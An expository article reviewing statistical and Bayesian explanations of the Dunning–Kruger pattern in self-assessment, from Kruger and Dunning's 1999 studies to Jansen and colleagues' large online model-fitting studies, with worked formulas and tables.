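# Rational and Bayesian models of the Dunning–Kruger pattern in self-assessment

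## The Dunning–Kruger pattern and how rational estimation can produce it

The Dunning–Kruger pattern is a relation between how well people do on a test and how well they think they did. The lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, and the highest scorers slightly underestimate themselves. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, for whom the pattern is named, attributed it largely to a lack of insight among the unskilled. Other researchers have used rational, or Bayesian, models of self-assessment to ask how much of the pattern would appear even if everyone estimated their results sensibly from imperfect evidence. Self-assessment here means a person's estimate of their own performance, usually of how many test items they got right.

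### The original studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. In one study of logical reasoning, 45 students answered 20 questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test. They then estimated how their general reasoning ability and their test score ranked against those of their classmates, and how many questions they had got right. The bottom quarter, eleven students, scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed their reasoning ability at the 68th and their test score at the 62nd. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly, but they had answered only 9.6 correctly. The top quarter scored on average at the 86th percentile but placed their test score at the 68th, and they estimated 14.0 correct answers when they had 16.9.

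The weakest and the strongest students guessed almost the same number. This is partly an accident of the small sample, since guesses and scores correlated at 0.54 in the grammar study, which had 84 students. But if guesses hardly vary while scores vary a lot, the weak will overestimate and the strong will underestimate, whatever the reason the guesses are so similar.

People can misjudge their score and their rank separately. A student who knows exactly how many answers she got right can still misjudge her rank if she is wrong about how her classmates did. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) calls an inflated score estimate "overestimation" and an inflated rank estimate "overplacement". Students in Kruger and Dunning's logic class placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, when the true average has to be about 50, but they barely overestimated their scores,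 guessing an average of 13.3 against an actual 12.9. In the grammar study, the top quarter estimated their scores about right but ranked themselves 19 percentile points too low. Kruger and Dunning think such students assume that their classmates also found the right answers. After grading five classmates' tests, the top students raised their estimates of their rank but not of their scores. Most of what follows concerns score estimates, which don't depend directly on how other people did.

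Kruger and Dunning explain the weakest students' errors in self-assessment by a "dual burden". People need the same skill to answer well as to notice a wrong answer, so the unskilled do both badly. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to see that she has. People pick the answer that looks best to them, so when they do not notice a mistake, they think they answered correctly.

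When students from their grammar study graded classmates' tests, the grades that the bottom quarter gave correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. In another experiment, 140 students attempted ten versions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then studied a ten-minute training packet on this kind of logic, and everyone reviewed their answers. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

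The training result is good evidence that skill helps people detect their errors, at least on a puzzle where a wrong rule can look convincing. Kruger and Dunning also reported that error detection statistically accounted for the benefit of training, but that analysis is weaker than it looks. If a student has no right answers, the number she classifies correctly is ten minus the number she marks as right. Untrained students in the bottom quarter classified 3.5 of their ten answers correctly, close to the 3.7 obtained by subtracting their estimate of 6.3 right answers from ten. In this group, error detection, the supposed cause, is therefore almost the same measure as the overestimate it is meant to explain.

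### Two kinds of regression

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection that regression to the mean could explain their results. People's estimates correlate imperfectly with their scores, so people with extreme scores will tend to give less extreme estimates. Kruger and Dunning conceded that this "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom. But they argued that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters about equally wrong, and the bottom quarter was far more wrong.

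The word "regression" refers to two different processes in this debate, and conflating them causes much of the confusion. One is a statistical artefact of the test. A score reflects both ability and luck, so when a researcher sorts people by score, the bottom group contains a disproportionate number of people who were unlucky. Suppose scores average 10 out of 20 and luck accounts for half of their variance, which gives the test a reliability of 0.5. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives the standard rule that a person's expected true level is the average score plus the reliability times the difference between their score and the average. Students who scored 4 therefore have an expected true level of about 7. If they know their ability perfectly and report 7, the researcher subtracts 4 and records an overestimate of 3 points.

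McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) explain in *Skill and self-knowledge* that the problem comes from using the same score twice, first to sort people by skill and then to calculate their error. Bad luck therefore both lowers a person's score and raises their apparent overestimate. The best remedy is to sort people by one set of items and measure their error on another.

The other process, shrinkage, happens inside the person. A student who is unsure how she did will rely on what she expected beforehand, so her estimate will move toward that expectation. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, describe this as an internal regression toward a prior mean, where the prior is what a person believes about her ability before she considers the evidence of the test. Shrinkage would occur even if the test measured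 skill without error, because the noise is in the student's sense of how she did.

The distinction affects what one can conclude about the people involved. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, remarks that even if regression explains the whole pattern, people of low ability are still overestimating how well they will do. That is true of shrinkage, where people of low ability do, on average, overestimate their ability. It fits the artefact less well, because the students in the example misjudged their score on one day but were right about their ability.

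Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, made the first full case against the dual-burden account. (Krueger, with a second "e", is a different psychologist from Kruger.) In a replication, they found that none of the candidate variables they measured mediated the link between low scores and inflated estimates. They proposed that the pattern comes from regression combined with a general habit of rating oneself better than average. Kruger and Dunning had thought regression could not explain the lopsidedness of the errors, but the habit can, because raising everyone's estimates increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either regression or the habit, the lopsidedness disappeared. Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that year, using a new analysis of their original data to argue that regression did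 not adequately account for their results.

In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, estimated how much of the pattern was an artefact of measurement error. They asked 124 students to estimate their scores on a 40-point course exam as they handed it in. The students sat a second exam five weeks later, and the team took the correlation between the two sets of scores, 0.50, as the test's reliability. The correction for measurement error divides the slope relating estimates to scores by the reliability, which here doubles it, and redraws the line through the same average point. This reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate from 8.4 points to 7.2 and the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2.

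Most of the overestimation among the lowest scorers remained after the correction, which was probably too large and so favored the critics. Scores on two exams five weeks apart differ for reasons other than luck, such as new material and changed study habits, so the estimate of 0.50 may well understate the first exam's reliability. At a debating tournament, where the judges' scores had a reliability of 0.85, the correction had even less effect, reducing the weakest debaters' overestimate of their score from 2.0 points to 1.9.

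But this correction removes only the noise in the test. The corrected line still reflects the noise in a student's own impression of how she did, which is what causes shrinkage. Ehrlinger and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that the artefact explains the pattern in these data, but their correction could not separate a special deficit among the unskilled from shrinkage that affects everyone alike.

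### How shrinkage works

Suppose a student expects to get m items right before she sees the test. Her uncertainty about this follows a normal distribution with variance V. Taking the test leaves her with a gut feeling, y, about her score. The feeling equals her true score, s, plus a random error with mean zero and variance N. Bayes's rule tells her to weight each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. *Posterior mean* (2026), a short mathematical note, gives the result for normal distributions:

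estimate = (m/V + y/N) / (1/V + 1/N)

Multiplying the top and bottom by V·N turns this into a plain weighted average:

estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·m, where w = V / (V + N)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the evidence is good and low when the evidence is noisy. Researchers cannot observe y, but the random errors cancel out over many people with the same true score, so their gut feelings average s. This gives the two expressions that matter:

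average estimate = w·s + (1 − w)·m

average error = (1 − w)(m − s)

On average, people who score below m overestimate themselves and people who score above m underestimate themselves, by an amount proportional to their distance from m.

Suppose all students expect to score 12 on a 20-item test, and this prior is as uncertain as their gut feeling about how they did, so w is 0.5. Students whose true score is 4 will on average estimate 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, which is 4 points too high. Students whose true score is 18 will on average estimate 15, which is 3 points too low. These errors arise even though all the students have equally good insight into their own answers.

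The formula also accounts for the unequal errors. Suppose the class averages 10, slightly below its expectation of m = 12. Students who score 4, six points below the average, overestimate their scores by 4 points, while students who score 16, six points above it, underestimate theirs by only 2. Kruger and Dunning's argument that regression should produce equal errors at both ends works only if m equals the class average.

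The exam data let us check whether the numbers are plausible. The quartile averages that Ehrlinger and colleagues report give a corrected slope of roughly 0.4. With that slope as w, the average score of 28.5 and average estimate of 32.0 imply a prior mean of about 34 out of 40. A student who scored 22 would then overestimate by about 7 points, and a student who scored 35 would be almost exactly right. This doesn't test the theory, because any straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 fits this form. But students who expected to do well and had only a fair sense of how the exam went would produce such a line, even if the lowest scorers were no worse than the others at judging their own performance.

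The formula makes the questionable assumption that the gut feeling errs equally in both directions. A student who confidently applies a wrong rule, as some in the card task may have done, has a feeling that is too high as well as noisy, so she will overestimate by more than the formula predicts.

### A straight line or a curve

In the dual-burden account, low scorers have noisier evidence about their own answers, which in this framework lowers their w. If the noise variance for the students who scored 4 is four times the prior variance, w falls to 0.2. With the same prior, their average estimate rises to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4, so they overestimate by 6.4 points instead of 4.

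Both versions produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, so observing it again does not show which is correct. They differ in the shape of the relation between scores and estimates. The table compares a constant w with one that rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 as scores go from 4 to 18.

| True score | Estimate with w fixed at 0.5 | Rising w | Estimate with rising w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 10.4 |
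| 11 | 11.5 | 0.35 | 11.65 |
| 18 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |

With a constant w, each seven-point step adds 3.5 to the estimate, so the line is straight. With a rising w, the lower step adds only 1.25 and the upper step adds 3.35, so the curve is nearly flat among weak students and steeper among strong ones. If w is a linear function of s, this curvature comes from the s squared term in w·s.

A straight line with an optimistic m is close to the noise-plus-bias account, in which everyone's self-estimates are equally noisy and usually too high. A bend of this kind would favour the view that low scorers respond less to evidence. It would not by itself show why they do, because w depends on V as well as N, and a strong prior lowers w just as poor evidence does. Four quartile averages from a few dozen students are far too coarse to show such a bend, which is why Jansen and colleagues recruited thousands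 of people for each of their studies.

### What "rational" means

In these models, "rational" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: updating correctly from the beliefs a person has, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Jansen and colleagues take people's beliefs as given and do not ask whether they are well calibrated. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, likewise do not assume that beliefs are accurate. The class that expects 12 and averages 10 will overestimate its scores by a point on average, so its members are too optimistic but still rational in this sense.

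Shrinkage is not a fault when the prior is accurate. If the class had expected 10, its errors would have averaged zero, and the students who estimated 8 would have had true scores that averaged 8. Overestimation at the bottom would appear only once a researcher grouped the students by their true scores, which the students did not know when they made their estimates. Moore and Healy therefore trace the apparent error to a difference in information between the person and the researcher. They do not believe that people are perfect Bayesians, and their predictions about who will overestimate and who will underestimate require only that people's estimates generally fall between what they expected and what the test suggested to them.

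## Theoretical models that need no special deficit in the unskilled

Shrinkage toward a shared expectation produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern even if the unskilled judge themselves as well as anyone else. Several researchers have built fuller models of this kind. The models differ in how they explain what pulls people's estimates together and why those estimates tend to be too high.

### Tests that are harder or easier than expected

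Moore and Healy begin with people who do not know in advance how hard a test will be. In Moore and Healy's version for a quiz, a person's score is S + L. S is the average score, which reflects how easy the quiz is, and L is her own skill or luck relative to other people. She expects S to be m, with variance v_S, and L to be zero, with variance v_L. Her gut feeling about her score after the quiz is again y, and its error has variance v_E. Bayes's rule then gives two estimates:

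own score = m + (y − m) × (v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

another person's score = m + (y − m) × v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

(The published formula for a person's own score seems to contain an error, since it uses the weight that belongs in the second line.) The second fraction is smaller because a surprisingly low score is only partly evidence of a hard quiz. She may also have done badly herself, which is not evidence of how others did.

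For a ten-item quiz with m = 5, v_S = 2, v_L = 1 and v_E = 1, the fractions are 3/4 and 1/2. If the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1, people will on average estimate 2 for themselves and 3 for someone else. They overestimate their scores by a point and think they did a point worse than others. If the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9, they estimate 8 for themselves and 7 for someone else, and both errors reverse.

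Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 trivia quizzes. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Moore and Healy report these averages:

| Quiz | Own score expected beforehand | Actual score | Own score estimated afterwards | Other person's score estimated afterwards |
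|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5.63 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Medium | 5.30 | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |

The results for the hard and easy quizzes matched the predictions. The medium quizzes were a little easier than the students expected, so the students should have placed themselves slightly above others, but they placed themselves slightly below. The average score on the hard quizzes was below 1, which left little room for underestimation and could by itself explain some of the overestimation.

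These results compare different tests, whereas the Dunning–Kruger pattern compares people on the same test, but the same equations apply to both. Suppose the quiz averages 5, as everyone expected. A student who scores 1 will estimate 2 for herself and 3 for someone else, so she thinks she is one point behind when she is four behind, while a student who scores 9 thinks she is one point ahead when she is four ahead. The weak student in this example knows she is below average, but the weakest students on Kruger and Dunning's logic test placed their scores at the 62nd percentile. The model can reproduce this only if people expected to beat their classmates before they started the test. Moore and Healy allow for such an expectation but do not explain it.

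### Noise plus bias

*Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (Burson, Larrick and Klayman, 2006) used the effect of task difficulty on estimated rank to challenge the dual-burden account. In its noise-plus-bias account, everyone has a noisy sense of their own rank, so estimates bunch together, and task difficulty shifts them all up or down.

Suppose people's estimates move only a fifth of the way from the 50th percentile toward their true rank. The bottom quarter, whose true ranks average 12.5, will estimate 42.5 on average, and the top quarter, whose true ranks average 87.5, will estimate 57.5. An easy task that adds 15 points to everyone's estimate gives estimates of 57.5 and 72.5, so the bottom quarter is wrong by 45 points and the top quarter by 15. A hard task that subtracts 15 points gives estimates of 27.5 and 42.5, so the top quarter is wrong by 45 points and the bottom quarter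 by 15. If poor insight among the unskilled were the main cause of the errors, the bottom quarter's estimates should be the least accurate on both tasks.

*Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (Krajč and Ortmann, 2007) describes the first experiment, in which students answered 20 easy or 20 hard questions about the University of Chicago. The easy questions produced the usual pattern. On the hard ones, everyone's estimates were lower, and weak and strong students misjudged their rank about equally. Two further studies, one with ten sets of questions and one with a word-building task, supported the account. The blog post *All Are Skill Unaware* quotes the overall finding that on difficult tasks "the worst performers are the most accurate" about their standing.

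This is good evidence that the size of a group's average error is a poor measure of its insight. It doesn't show that the weakest students have good insight, because a general tendency to guess low will put their estimates near their true rank whatever they know about themselves. On the hard questions, weak students also estimated their scores better than strong students did. Unless students lowered their expectations as soon as they saw the questions, Moore and Healy's model implies the opposite, because the weakest students' scores would fall furthest below what they expected.

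The psychologist Nathaniel Haines formalized the noise-plus-bias account in 2021 with a model in which perceived performance depends on (skill + bias) / noise. Perception is accurate when bias is 0 and noise is 1. If skill is measured on a scale where 0 means getting half the answers right, and the cumulative normal curve converts skill into a share of right answers, a person with a skill of −0.84 gets 20% right and a person with 0.84 gets 80%. A noise of 2 halves both skill values, so these people think they got 34% and 66%. Noise flattens the line that relates estimates to scores, and bias raises it. With a bias of 0.5 as well, the estimates become 43% and 75%, so the weak person overestimates by 23 points and the strong person underestimates by only 5.

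Dividing (skill + 0.5) by 2 is the same as averaging skill with 0.5. Bayesians who expected to get 69% right and gave that expectation as much weight as the evidence from the test would therefore produce the same line. A general bias and an optimistic prior can thus describe the same data. The noise-plus-bias account does, however, rule out noise that varies with skill, so it would fail if low scorers' estimates required a larger noise value than high scorers' did.

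### A class bunched at the bottom

Krajč and Ortmann suggest that the pattern comes from who took the tests. Almost all of Kruger and Dunning's participants were Cornell undergraduates, and Cornell accepted only 29% of its applicants. If a university admits only the upper tail of a bell curve, most of its students will be bunched near the bottom of the remaining range, with a few far above them. Grades do little to tell them apart, since the share of A's at Cornell rose from 17.5% in 1965 to 40% in 2000.

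Their simplest example has fifteen students, with eight at skill level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Everyone is equally prone to misjudge their level by one or two steps, but no one can place themselves below 1 or above 4. The students at level 1 can therefore err only upward, and they overrate themselves by 0.74 of a level on average. The student at level 4 underrates herself by the same amount on average. The two at level 3 can err in both directions and underrate themselves by only 0.3 on average, so the top three students underrate themselves by an average of 0.45. This is smaller than the bottom group's error because only one of the three is at the edge of the scale. A version with 101 levels also gave large overestimation at the bottom and smaller underestimation at the top.

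Krajč and Ortmann call these "unbiased judgements based on biased information", but they are not Bayesian judgements in the sense used so far. The fifteen students place themselves at 2.1 on average when the true average is 1.7. A student who knew that more than half the class was at level 1 would lower her estimate.

The argument makes a risky prediction, because it needs both the bunching and the edge. Krajč and Ortmann offered no data. In *How unaware are the unskilled?*, Schlösser, Dunning, Kruger and colleagues (2013) tested whether data showing the pattern met these assumptions and, if so, whether the model reproduced people's errors. Across their three studies, the model failed to predict the misjudgments of poor performers but did much better for top performers. Jansen and colleagues regard this as a refutation, because the assumptions did not fit Kruger and Dunning's original data.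 That seems right for this model, but the result does not count against shrinkage, which requires neither a skewed class nor an edge.

### Doubt about one's own forecast

People can also misjudge a task they have not yet finished, when they have no final impression of their performance to combine with a prior. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (*Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, 2017) studied this with 410 people in Paris and Montreal, who solved anagrams in a game of double or quits. After an easy training level, players could take their winnings or risk part of them on a harder level. They then faced the same choice again. Players estimated their chance of passing each level rather than a score.

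The least able third put their chances of passing at 45% for the middle level and 34% for the top level, but only 4% and 1% passed. The most able third put their chances of passing the training level at 79%, and 98% passed.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues explain both errors by doubt. Their "intuitive Bayesians" may have an accurate forecast, p, but they are unsure of it, and so they also give some weight to the opposite outcome:

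confidence = μ·p + (1 − μ)·D

D is 0 for someone whose forecast favours carrying on and 1 for someone whose forecast favours stopping. If μ is 0.81, a forecast of 98% becomes 79%. If μ is 0.67, a forecast of 1% becomes 34%. This makes able people less confident and less able people more confident, although both started with accurate forecasts.

Those values of μ come from the same gaps they are supposed to explain, so the match is a weak test of the model. The predictions about learning test it better. New experience should change people's confidence only slowly, and it did. In a regression of confidence after four rounds on initial confidence, the coefficient was between 0.79 and 0.90. After the training level, the less able players who carried on were about as confident about the harder levels as the most able. Players who had taken longer to pass the training level were more confident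 about the middle level, other things equal, though less likely to pass it. But only players who chose to carry on gave these later estimates. Among those who passed the training level, 54% of the least able third carried on, compared with 91% of the most able, and those who did were probably the confident ones. Selection could therefore explain some of the apparent failure to learn.

### Simulating the whole pattern

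Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked how many of 100 people of their age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. Greenberg and Cobeta then simulated people with known skill to see which assumptions would reproduce this pattern.

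Random error in people's self-estimates did not produce the pattern, even when its standard deviation was twice that of skill, because the errors cancelled out at every level of skill. This helps show that noise in the other models flattens the line relating self-estimates to skill only if something turns it into a pull toward the middle. That can happen when people know their evidence is poor and stay close to what they expected, or when the scale has an upper or lower limit. When Greenberg and Cobeta pulled everyone's simulated estimate toward the average and then added 6 IQ points, the simulated line nearly matched the real one.

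However, they chose the strength of the pull and the size of the addition to fit the data, and two adjustable numbers can match any straight line. They estimate that the test correlated at 0.75 with general intelligence, so measurement error caused some of the flatness, but they could not tell how much. They also doubt that the pull is entirely rational. Adults have had years of evidence about how clever they are, yet self-placement rose by only seven percentile points from the bottom quarter to the top.

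Greenberg and Cobeta point out that a published graph comparing people's ratings of their own physical attractiveness with other people's ratings of them has much the same shape as the Dunning–Kruger graph. People don't need to be attractive to judge attractiveness, so the dual-burden account can hardly explain the attractiveness result. Something else can evidently produce the pattern, though it need not be the main cause in tests of logic or grammar.

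### What a matching line leaves open

These models all show that a mechanism could produce the pattern, but not that it does. A real deficit among the unskilled could also produce it.

Danvers, in *What Replication Couldn't Tell Us*, reports that simulating a true Dunning–Kruger mechanism produces two further signs: a bend in the line, and errors whose spread varies with skill. The bend is probably the more reliable sign. People with noisier evidence will give more scattered estimates if they take that evidence at face value, but a Bayesian gives it less weight, which reduces the scatter. If the noise variance rises from one to four times the prior variance, the variance of the Bayesian's estimates around their average falls from 0.25 to 0.16 of the prior variance.

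Krajč and Ortmann object that Krueger and Mueller used the better-than-average effect to explain the pattern when that effect itself needs explaining. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, argue that most people can rationally rate themselves above the median. Suppose half of all drivers are unskilled and 40% of those have an accident in their first year, while skilled drivers have none. Each of the 80% of drivers who had no accident can correctly conclude that they have a 62.5% chance of being in the skilled half.

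But if people start with accurate beliefs and report the percentile they expect to hold, their reports must average 50. The students who took Kruger and Dunning's logic test averaged 61, so their expectations were probably too high before they saw a question. Krajč and Ortmann suggest that new students at an elite university overestimate their standing because most of them came from the top of their school classes and have not yet adjusted their beliefs. If so, the optimism should fade over a semester of informative grades.

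## Fitting rational models to thousands of online test-takers

Jansen and colleagues wrote a Bayesian model of how a person judges her results after a test. They fitted two versions of it to thousands of people's score estimates and compared the fits to distinguish a straight line from a bent one.

### From single answers to an expected score

The earlier formulas started from a gut feeling about the whole score, whereas this model starts from single answers. Its first part is the Rasch model, which psychometricians use to estimate ability from test results. Each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, measured on the same scale:

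P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if her ability is one point above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one point below.

The people in these studies received no feedback, so their only evidence was their own sense of having been right. The model therefore includes an error rate, ε, which is the probability that a person is mistaken about whether a given answer was right. She can think she is right either because she is, or because she has failed to notice a mistake:

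P(thinks she is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

If ε is 0.4, someone with an 80% chance of being right will think they are right 56% of the time, and someone with a 20% chance will think so 44% of the time. A large difference in skill becomes a small difference in how often the two people think they are right. If ε is 0.5, both think they are right half the time, and their impressions carry no information about their ability.

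A peer reviewer suggested adding a term for lucky guesses. Every question had five options, so the probability of a correct answer becomes 0.2 plus 0.8 times the probability given by the Rasch model.

The model also assumes that people have beliefs before the test about their ability and the difficulty of each question. These priors are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered on μ for ability and 0 for difficulty. Bayes's rule combines them with a person's impressions of her answers to give a posterior distribution for her ability. To predict her self-estimate, Jansen and colleagues drew thousands of abilities from this posterior, calculated the chance of answering an average question correctly at each ability, and multiplied the average of these chances by the number of questions.

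Even with ε at 0, simulated people with low scores on a ten-question test overestimated themselves and those with high scores underestimated themselves, because ten answers are too few to override the prior. Raising μ raises the whole line. Setting μ to 0.5 produced much more overestimation, and setting it to −0.5 made all but the lowest scorers underestimate themselves. Raising ε flattens the line. So μ corresponds to m in the earlier weighted average, and a higher ε lowers w.

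This is the constant-error model, in which everyone has the same ε. The score-dependent model replaces it with

ε = ε0 − α × (share correct)

With ε0 = 0.4 and α = 0.3, the error rate falls from 0.4 for someone with no right answers to 0.1 for someone with a perfect score. Low scorers then stay close to their prior and high scorers follow the evidence, so the line relating self-estimates to actual scores curves.

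Jansen and colleagues call the first version the "Bayesian inference model", but both versions are Bayesian. In both, people reason correctly from what they have noticed, so neither version attributes overestimation to bad inference. The versions differ in whether low scorers have poorer evidence.

### The pilot

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018) compared the two versions without the guessing term. They recruited 250 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to answer 20 logic questions from a 2007 law school admission test. They analysed 226 of them, after excluding people who finished in under ten minutes, had attended law school or had taken the admission test before. As a group, these 226 people underestimated their scores, averaging 9.39 correct answers but estimating 8.10.

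The score-dependent model fitted slightly better. A likelihood-ratio test, used to check whether an extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would, gave a value of 6.18, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But Jansen and colleagues had few participants with very high or low scores, and they concluded that there was "only weak evidence" for the more complex model.

They also compared the models on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for the better model. They correctly report that the score-dependent model had the lower BIC, but the printed values, 1282.26 for that model and 1281.60 for the constant-error model, are swapped. Recalculating both from the reported squared errors shows this, but reproduces the printed values only with a sample size of 250, the number of people recruited. With the 226 people analysed,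 the score-dependent model's advantage shrinks from 0.66 to about 0.2, which is practically a tie.

### The 2021 studies

To get enough people with extreme scores, Jansen and colleagues aimed for 4,000 responses to each of two tests, one of grammar and one of logical reasoning. They used the closest versions of Kruger and Dunning's original questions that they could obtain. They preregistered their sample size, stopping rule and exclusion criteria. In simulations based on pilot data, 85% of grammar samples and 82% of logic samples of this size had favoured the score-dependent model.

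The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, received a flat $2 for the grammar test or $3 for the logic test, and could take both. They estimated their score out of 20 before and after answering, but the analysis used only the later estimate. Jansen and colleagues excluded people who twice failed questions about the instructions or who finished in under five minutes, as well as responses with a repeated or missing IP address. This left 3,515 of 3,860 grammar responses and 3,543 of 3,901 logic responses. Including everyone gave substantially the same results.

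| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Mean estimate | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Constant-error model | ε = 0.40, μ = 0.05 | ε = 0.45, μ = −0.10 |
| Score-dependent model | ε0 = 0.45, α = 0.10, μ = 0.05 | ε0 = 0.50, α = 0.15, μ = −0.15 |
| BIC, constant-error | 19,303.07 | 19,846.55 |
| BIC, score-dependent | 19,274.29 | 19,797.82 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 36.95 | 56.91 |
| Log Bayes factor | 16.14 | 26.15 |

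The score-dependent model fitted clearly better on both tests. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. If the Bayes factors are given as natural logarithms, the grammar data were about ten million times more probable under the score-dependent model, and the ratio was even larger for the logic data. A quadratic curve also fitted both datasets better than a straight line, so the bend does not depend on the details of the Bayesian model.

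Mazor and Fleming (2021), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited*, a commentary in the same journal, credited this combination of modelling and large-scale replication with shedding new light on what drives the effect. (Fleming had been one of the study's peer reviewers.)

### How much better the better model is

With thousands of participants, even a slight bend can be statistically unmistakable. Moving from the constant-error to the score-dependent model reduced the squared error by about 1.0% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Neither model predicts individuals well, though this isn't a fatal objection, since both are meant to describe the average estimate at each score. The standard deviations of people's estimates, 3.91 and 4.05, imply that the score-dependent model explains about 9% of the variance in grammar and 5% in logic, compared with 8% and 4% for the constant-error model.

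The fitted error rates also differ less than one might expect from the phrase "unskilled and unaware." As scores rise from 0 to 20, ε falls from 0.45 to 0.35 in grammar and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic. Jansen and colleagues searched in steps of 0.05, so these drops are only two and three steps. For people within one standard deviation of the average grammar score, ε lies between about 0.42 and 0.38.

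Small changes in ε near 0.5 matter more than they seem to. At ε = 0.45, people with an 80% and a 20% chance of being right think they are right 53% and 47% of the time. At 0.35, the figures are 59% and 41%, so the gap triples. Under the model's assumptions, the best grammar students have considerably more informative impressions than the worst, but few people scored near either end, where the two versions differ most.

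The parameter ε also can't be read literally as the share of answers that people misjudge, because the bend could come from firmer priors among low scorers instead of poorer evidence. Jansen and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the ability prior at 1, but in their simulations, a tighter prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no errors gave nearly the same line as the standard prior with ε = 0.35. They acknowledge this and say that their conclusions fit either explanation, which is presumably why their title refers to "insensitivity to evidence".

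Another difficulty is that both versions give everyone the same prior mean. In the pilot, the scores people predicted beforehand correlated at 0.18 with their actual scores, so more able people expected to do slightly better. If expectations rise with skill mainly among the better performers, they could add to the bend. Researchers could check this using the estimates participants gave before the 2021 tests.

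Finally, ε assigns the same probability to two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and doubting a right one. The dual-burden account is mainly about the first. A single total at the end of a test cannot separate them, which is one reason other researchers have asked test-takers how confident they are in each answer.

### Limits, luck and guessing

A bend might also come from the test or the scale. Krajč and Ortmann's explanation required both a class of students bunched together in ability and a scale with limits, but Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that the limits alone can produce the whole pattern.

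Magnus and Peresetsky used exam results from 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their grade out of 100 after finishing the first half of a statistics exam. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within three points of their grade. Magnus and Peresetsky first removed each year's average error from the predictions. They then assumed that a student's impression of her grade equals the actual grade plus random error, and that if this impression falls outside the scale, she predicts a grade at or somewhat inside the limit. This gives an S-shaped curve, with overestimation at the bottom and underestimation at the top. The curve fit the average predictions closely enough that they called the pattern "a statistical artifact".

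That conclusion is too strong, because the model matched the average predictions closely only when its random error had a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13. When Magnus and Peresetsky fitted the model to individual predictions instead, the error's standard deviation was a realistic 12.7, but the curve no longer matched the averages well for students with high grades.

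The same mechanism can explain little of the overestimation in the 2021 studies. Individual estimates scatter by a little under 4 points around the fitted curves. If people's impressions of their score were right on average and scattered this much, a limit at zero would raise the average estimate of people who scored 4 by only about 0.3 of a point. Limits at both ends should also flatten both ends of the curve, whereas under the score-dependent model the line gets steeper toward the top.

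Luck in the scores is a more serious concern. Jansen and colleagues used the score as their closest approximation to ability, but luck could account for up to about two fifths of the variance in scores on these 20-question tests. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence evolved as a credible signal of ability, which would make abler people more overconfident. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they reanalysed large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and estimates, and found that abler people were the most overconfident. Their result concerns the average size of people's errors at each level of ability, so it does not directly test whether low scorers respond less to evidence. It does show that findings can depend heavily on treating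 a score as ability.

Guessing makes luck especially important among low scorers. Someone who picks at random among five options will get 4 out of 20 on average, and whether she gets 2 or 6 depends only on luck. Suppose half the people who scored 4 guessed at random and gave careless estimates that averaged 10, while the other half tried and estimated 8. The group's average estimate is then 9. If nobody who scored 14 was guessing, careless participants have raised only the lower end of the line. The guessing term in the Jansen model does not cover this case, because it represents people who know that some of their right answers were lucky, not people who have stopped trying.

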